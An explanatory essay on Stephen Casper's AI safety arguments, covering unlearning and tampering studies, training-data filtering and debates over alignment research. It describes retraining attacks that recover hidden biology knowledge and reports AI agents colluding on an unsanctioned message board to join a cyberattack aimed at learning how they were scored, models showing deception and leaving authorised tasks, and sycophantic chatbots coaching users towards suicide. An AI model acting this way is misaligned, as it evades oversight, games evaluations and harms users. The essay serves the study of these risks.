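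The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove its knowledge of biology that has legitimate uses but could also help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with a four-option multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores 25%, and tried to bring the knowledge back with five prompt-based attacks and six kinds of tampering.

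To rank the methods, the researchers calculated an unlearning score:

score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (fall that would bring biology accuracy down to guessing)

A perfect method scores 1. Representation rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the unwanted material, scored highest. It cut biology accuracy from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one percentage point, for a score of (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96.

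But the model still had the knowledge. The best prompt-based attack raised its accuracy only from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An auditor who relied on prompts would have judged the unlearning a success. The other methods that left the model usable had the same weakness, and the only one that held up fairly well under tampering impaired the model's ability to write fluently. Current unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge more than they remove it, so a little further training can restore it.

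Tampering serves as a stress test for models that users can only prompt. The better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied its own prompt-based attacks, which it kept secret from the researchers outside the institute, and retraining matched or beat those on 60 models. Tampering can therefore give a cautious estimate of what somebody might later achieve with a new prompt.

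These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because all 65 models descend from the same original and most are successive versions produced by the same eight methods. A cautious estimate can also greatly overstate the risk. For example, a regulator might restrict a closed model because tampering raised its score to 66%, even though ordinary users could not tamper with it unless somebody stole the model or its developer let customers retrain it.

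Tampering tests directly measure a real risk of open-weight models, but developers have not always run them. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its safety testing before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not report any tampering tests. A regulator could require such tests before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Since unlearning leaves much of the dangerous knowledge in a model, developers could try not to teach it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. The stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A more selective version used a small classifier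 in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary ones on general tests, and no better than guessing on the harder of two biology tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, the fragments into which models divide text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with other safeguards, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps in earlier studies. Someone who tampers with a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge rather than uncover knowledge that the developer hid.

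That also explains the method's main weakness. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model could search the web. Adding a safeguard similar to representation rerouting helped, but no defence withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplying the information in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests.

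O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because someone able to retrain a model at all can usually do it for longer. They suspect that good training material would be harder to obtain than extra training time. The biology dataset and tests they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but the researchers did not test this. Their models were also small and weak by the standards of the time.

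Both tampering studies measured danger with multiple-choice questions about biology. At the March 2026 conference, Anka Reuel argued that a test used to support policy must measure what the policy claim requires. A biology test measures some of the knowledge a weapon-maker would need but none of the laboratory skill. A low score after tampering is therefore useful evidence about a safeguard, but a regulator cannot conclude from it alone that a model is safe to release.

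Staff at the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote both papers, and Casper gave the institute as his affiliation on *Deep Ignorance*. Because the institute is a government body, its involvement is better evidence of official interest than a citation would be, but it does not show that a regulator or court has based a decision on the results.

### Whether tamper resistance serves governance

Casper's work on tamper resistance, the ability of a safeguard to survive changes to the model, looks much like ordinary safety engineering. Reuel and colleagues exclude research that directly improves the safety of AI systems unless it supports governance. They include work on models that resist modification because such models would give governments another way to prevent misuse.

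Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, so a government worried about a dangerous one may think it can only allow or block the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access, with release decisions based on concrete, testable safety criteria. Tamper resistance could be one criterion, provided regulators have a trustworthy way to measure it.

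But when a developer filters its own model, a rival's unfiltered model is still available. Casper made the same point about safe models in general at the March conference, with the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion as his example. He concluded that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem and that no agenda is serious if it ignores the spread of unsafe systems. By that standard, tamper resistance remains only a technical fix until laws, customer demand or industry norms lead most developers of capable open models to adopt it.

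His later work covers more of the ecosystem. In March 2026, he and his co-authors published *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which sorts safeguards by the stage at which they apply: choosing training data, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after release. The last stage matters most for his argument about proliferation because it includes tracing where a modified model came from. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, cites this paper and a June piece by Casper on evaluating open-weight models in proportion to their risks.

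In June 2026 Casper told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he was spending only about half his time on governance. He said that if researchers could make open models ten times more resistant to tampering in the next few years, the technical problems of AI safety might be solved well enough for him to leave safeguards research and work on governance full-time. So he regards tamper resistance as technical work that governance needs, separate from governance itself. He also exempts it from his objections to alignment research, because it limits what a model can do.

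The tenfold target is hard to assess because Casper did not say how he would measure it. *Deep Ignorance* had already reported an improvement of more than ten times over earlier safeguards, but still described the result as modest in absolute terms. Another tenfold improvement would make misuse harder, but it would not address information supplied in the prompt or make a careless developer use the method. Casper called the prediction a "hot take" and said only that he might leave.

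### An allied argument for building tools

Some people who build tools for evaluating AI agents give technical researchers similar advice, based on the history of other industries. Satellite images made methane leaks visible and traceable to particular operators, which gave the operators a reason to repair them and regulators a standard to enforce. Cheap pasteurisation made safe milk normal, and mandatory standards followed. They argue that AI governance needs better measurements and cheaper oversight, and that technically skilled people can contribute more by building these than by doing safety work inside companies or moving into politics.

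Much of this matches Casper's own research, including the goal of letting outsiders examine models without exposing trade secrets. Both also reflect the view that safety work inside a company will give way to commercial pressure unless something outside the company changes its incentives.

Casper and the toolmakers disagree about politics. The toolmakers regard it as a crowded field in which technical people lose their advantage. Casper has taken a post at a school of public policy, and he told Shapira that he favours taxing AI companies, limiting their resources and making them more liable for harm. The toolmakers also expect more from markets than he does. They hope public rankings of bad behaviour, such as deception, will make companies compete to reduce it, and that customers will demand thorough evaluation once it becomes cheap. Casper puts more trust in legal duties, and the agent indexes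 give him some support, since developers who were free to choose what to disclose published much less about safety than about what their products could do.

The toolmakers believe that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack good enough measurements to do it. This lack may be the obstacle with hidden abilities, which auditors could easily miss without tampering tests. But Casper told Shapira that the most worrying AI failures of 2025 were ones researchers had known how to prevent since 2023. If he is right, the companies responsible needed someone with the power to make them use the methods they already had more than they needed a better test.

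## The case against prioritising alignment research, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, Stephen Casper argued in the post *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that inventing better methods may be the wrong priority if companies already have methods that would prevent most AI failures and don't use them. By June 2026, he wanted some alignment research to stop.

### The 2025 post

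The post begins with a question AI safety researchers often ask each other: "What are your timelines?" Casper thinks the question assumes a single critical moment at which humanity either secures a safe future or loses it. He instead expects a long series of problems, because he thinks many actors will have transformative AI. He considers the alternative, a monopoly held by a small coalition, unlikely. He argues that nuclear weapons could have let one country control the world in the 1940s, but no country achieved this.

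In 2022 Casper listed keeping dangerous actors away from the technology as a condition of lasting safety, but by 2025 he was planning for that condition to fail. His nuclear example only partly supports this, since fewer than ten countries have the bomb after eighty years. Fissile material is hard to get, and the difficulty of getting advanced computer chips might similarly limit the spread of AI. But anyone can copy a model whose developer has published it, so the comparison with fissile material holds only for building new models.

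Casper argues that once AI has spread, alignment is enough for safety only if the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe comes from systemic effects, in which many actors together cause harm that none of them chose. He doubts that either condition will hold. Nuclear technology already does what its users want, whether that is generating electricity or destroying a city, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons that engineers can't fix.

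Casper also explains why the field still concentrates on alignment. Most AI safety researchers have technical training and look for well-posed technical problems. The focus suits AI companies too, because it presents AI as the danger and the companies as the ones who can control it, possibly making trillions of dollars in profit. That is a good reason to examine the companies' claims closely, but it doesn't make those claims false.

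Casper would put three other things first: building governments' capacity to deal with AI, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

### Whether alignment is already good enough

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that Casper was attacking a view almost nobody holds. He said practically every alignment researcher he could think of also worried about governance. Casper answered that much of the field acts as if alignment were enough, including most people who study interpretability or deception. Byrnes called this circular, since it treats doing alignment research as proof that someone thinks nothing else matters. Another commenter was a counterexample, someone who did technical work because it was what they were best at, but who broadly shared Casper's view and gave almost all their donations to AI governance.

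Byrnes also argued that alignment is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Without it, he wrote, people will eventually have a recipe for powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die, and more and more of them will use it because it pays. Casper thought a catastrophe was very unlikely to come from people following the best safety practices of their time. Byrnes agreed, but didn't see why that made the practices less worth developing. He complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was still studying potential pandemic viruses under inadequate BSL-2 precautions. In his view, this was a reason to get laboratories to use BSL-4, the highest level of containment, and didn't mean that inventing BSL-4 had been a waste of time.

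Casper replied that he meant the leading companies and their allies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified. He was glad that BSL-4 exists and wasn't saying that alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He added that progress in alignment also speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous.

Earlier in the exchange, he had made a much bolder claim, that we are more likely than not "already sufficiently good" at alignment. Most of his disagreement with Byrnes comes from this claim. If Casper is right, the main task is to make developers use the methods they have. If he is wrong, a developer could follow every current best practice and still lose control of its system. The post gives little support for the claim. Its evidence is the history of war and engineering disasters, in which the machines had no goals of their own. One commenter objected that Casper had left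 out this difference.

### Whether smarter AI would change the problem

Another commenter rejected the word "neverending", arguing that people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter, so AI systems far more capable than humans would soon make today's institutional difficulties obsolete. In this commenter's view, humanity faces at most a few decades of danger, during which it hands control to some kind of successor, and whether that successor shares human preferences is largely a technical question.

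Casper answered that this kind of view depends on ordinary institutions losing control to a small regime, which he thought unlikely. He added that people could use the view to justify harmful actions. The commenter had meant something milder, that governments had already changed with the internet and the spread of democracy and would change again. Casper apologised for seeming to suggest that the commenter wanted people to lose control, but he didn't respond to the rest.

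The commenter is right that present institutions are a poor guide to a world with such systems. But greater intelligence doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Two governments in an arms race may understand each other perfectly and still have good reasons for distrust. Better AI could help them verify a treaty or help each look for an advantage.

A month after Casper's post, Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute gave a fuller answer in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025). He assumes that developers have built artificial superintelligence, systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task, and argues that the basic danger is the power these systems provide, whoever or whatever wields it. They might, for instance, help someone discover a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity. One company can train its model to refuse such requests, but militaries, other developers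 and people who retrain an open model may not want the same limits. So expecting extremely capable AI is not enough reason to make alignment the priority.

Nielsen also has a better argument than Casper about the companies. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to satisfy customers and governments that want well-behaved products, and they will pay for more of it as they grow. They have much less reason to pay for stronger public institutions or for defences against other people's models. A researcher can accept this and move to governance without thinking badly of anyone who stays in alignment. The argument is weaker for problems that customers can't see, such as a model that hides its aims during testing, because companies may neglect those too. Nielsen wrote "I wish I knew" when asked what to do instead, and he doesn't have a complete alternative.

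### From a low priority to a halt

In his June 2026 interview with Shapira, Casper named three lines of research that he was "pretty sure" he would stop if he could do so by pressing a button: scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided; automated alignment research, in which AI does the alignment work; and superalignment, which tries to ensure that systems smarter than people follow their creators' goals. This is a much stronger position than the one he gave Byrnes, that alignment got too much attention.

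Casper argued against prioritising alignment research because it prevents only the disasters that well-meaning people would otherwise cause by mistake. He also considered it ideal for safety washing, because a company can build whatever it wants and advertise its alignment work without facing questions about its power or business model. Worst of all, in his view, alignment research may encourage companies to deploy so many more systems that total risk goes up.

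Casper would also slow AI development tenfold if he could, and the two proposals should be considered together. If the research stopped while companies kept building at full speed, they would have equally powerful systems and fewer ways to supervise them. Stopping the research would then reduce risk only if the lack of good methods made the companies hold back.

His exemption for research that only reduces what a system can do, such as his own work on capability suppression, makes sense for misuse. A terrorist would get far more help from a perfectly obedient model with knowledge of dangerous biology than from a model without that knowledge. But his other complaints still apply to such research. A company can advertise its filtered training data as easily as its alignment research, and a developer that trusts a tamper-resistant safeguard may release models it would otherwise have kept private.

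### DALL-E 2 and the chatbot failures of 2025

Casper's favourite example comes from image generation, where he has studied non-consensual sexual deepfakes. OpenAI, which released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, filtered the training data and users' prompts, tested the system for misuse, kept the model on its own servers and banned users who broke the rules. Casper told Shapira that he had looked for an online community that consistently used DALL-E 2 for deepfakes but had never found one.

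Stable Diffusion followed in August. It was about as capable, but its developers had trained it on largely unfiltered internet data, including pornography, and anyone could download it. Users then built on it with better models, datasets and guides. Casper said that by 2026, someone who knew the right websites could photograph him and produce a fake nude before he finished a short talk.

The deepfake case supports Casper's view that safety depends on the whole ecosystem, but it is weaker evidence against alignment in particular. OpenAI's filtering was an early form of the capability suppression he favours, and a less careful rival undid its benefit within four months. Deepfakes also harm one victim at a time, which gives society many chances to respond, so the case has little bearing on a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

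He also cited chatbot failures that he thought researchers had long known how to prevent. In April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became so eager to please that, according to Casper, it sometimes coached users towards suicide. Later that year Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, and around the new year it let users undress people in photographs. He said that restricting what users could do would have been enough to prevent the last failure. None of the failures involved a deceptive AI or even an agent carrying out a complex task.

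These are good examples of carelessness, but Casper uses OpenAI as the model of care in 2022 and as an example of a careless company three years later. His next argument requires sorting developers into the careful and the careless, which is hard when the same company appears in both groups.

### Ten or a hundred careless disasters for every careful one

Casper told Shapira that for every catastrophe caused by a benevolent person following best practices, he expected "10 or 100" from people who ignored those practices or wanted to do harm. At those ratios, perfect alignment used only by careful, benevolent developers would prevent about 9% of catastrophes (1 in 11) or about 1% (1 in 101).

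That result depends on the assumptions that alignment research helps only developers who are already careful and that all the disasters are equally bad. But if the research makes it easier to be careful, some other developers may take more care too. The table shows what happens when each assumption changes. All its figures are illustrative, and Casper's ratio is itself a guess.

| Assumption | Harm prevented at 10 to 1 | Harm prevented at 100 to 1 |
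|---|---|---|
| Only careful developers benefit, and all disasters are equally bad | 9% | 1% |
| As above, but 80% of the other disasters come from carelessness, and cheaper methods prevent a quarter of those | 27% | 21% |
| Only careful developers benefit, but their disasters are 50 times as bad as the others | 83% | 33% |

The second row shows that even a moderate spread of cheaper safety methods brings a substantial benefit at either ratio, which is why the cost of safety matters so much. Casper can reply that cheap prevention didn't stop the failures of 2025. He could add that obedient systems also benefit malicious users, which the table leaves out.

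The third row is closer to Shapira's objection. Shapira thinks that a misaligned superintelligence would leave no chance to try again, and he puts the probability of doom at around 50%. Casper puts it at 5% to 10%. He agreed that he expects the world to get retries, but insisted that his ratio was a separate point. Even if the first failure were final, he said, it would probably come from somebody who hadn't used the available safeguards. This assumes that those safeguards would have worked on a superintelligence, the same claim that Casper and Byrnes disagreed about.

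### The Jevons paradox

Casper's argument that alignment could increase total risk comes from the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. More efficient steam engines burned less coal for the same work, but they also made steam power cheaper, so people used more of it and total coal consumption could rise. Casper thinks safer AI may work the same way:

total risk = risk per deployment × number of deployments

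Suppose, again for illustration, that alignment research halves the risk of each deployment and companies respond by deploying three times as many systems. Total risk becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. If they deploy only one and a half times as many, it falls to 0.75 times what it was. In general, the research increases total risk only if deployments grow by a larger factor than the risk of each one falls. If that risk fell tenfold, deployments would have to grow more than tenfold for total risk to rise.

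Two complications strengthen Casper's argument. Companies might use better alignment to deploy more powerful systems as well as more of them, which could partly offset the fall in risk per deployment. Research might also amount to safety washing, making systems look safer without making them safer. Risk per deployment would then stay the same, and every extra deployment would add to the total risk.

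Casper gave Shapira no estimate of how strongly companies respond, saying only that he struggled to see how AI was not already in this situation. Nielsen gives the best example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had challenged Casper's 2022 post, began developing it in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build more powerful AI.

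So alignment research can increase deployment, perhaps enormously. But RLHF also made chatbots more useful, which would have increased their use even if it had done nothing for safety, and nobody knows how soon the race would have started without RLHF. We can't tell from one example whether the growth in deployment outweighed the fall in risk. This is too little evidence to justify stopping three fields of research, but it is enough to ask researchers to consider what their work will allow companies to release.

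### Events since the interview

An incident unlike Casper's 2025 examples occurred within weeks. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78*. In August the evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation they were taking.

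An alignment researcher could fairly say that this is the kind of failure alignment research is meant to prevent, since agents at a leading company worked together towards a goal nobody had given them. Casper could say that OpenAI had failed to contain its agents and that outsiders had no power to check its precautions. California took a similar view when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

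Both readings are reasonable, but the break-in counts more against Casper's claim that alignment is already good enough. Pazzanese (2026) wrote in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that rogue agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google, as well as OpenAI, had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. If Casper counts all four companies as careless, hardly any careful developers are left, and his ratio becomes true almost by definition.

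Casper's own work that autumn was about deliberate misuse. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. It counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Casper told Pazzanese that recent events had not prompted the project. He predicted that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This prediction can be tested fairly only if people agree beforehand on what counts as poorly safeguarded. It also can't settle the argument with Byrnes, because a terrorist attack is malicious by definition and is not evidence of how often careful developers will cause accidents.

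METR's October review of Anthropic bears more directly on that argument. It assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Byrnes's side can point out that this protection will not last, because capabilities are growing. For Casper's side, limited capability is exactly what he wants to preserve, and they can add that it took an outside reviewer to show how weak the company's evidence was. On either reading, the review is evidence against the view that developers have already mastered alignment.

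In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Alignment research seems to have stopped a risky deployment, because OpenAI might have released the model without the tests, although this depended on OpenAI choosing to act on the results. But the decision also fits the first step of the Jevons argument. If poor alignment is keeping a model off the market, improving its alignment will lead to its release, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Tests that reveal danger can therefore discourage deployment, while methods that reduce danger can encourage it, and Casper's objection applies much more to the methods.
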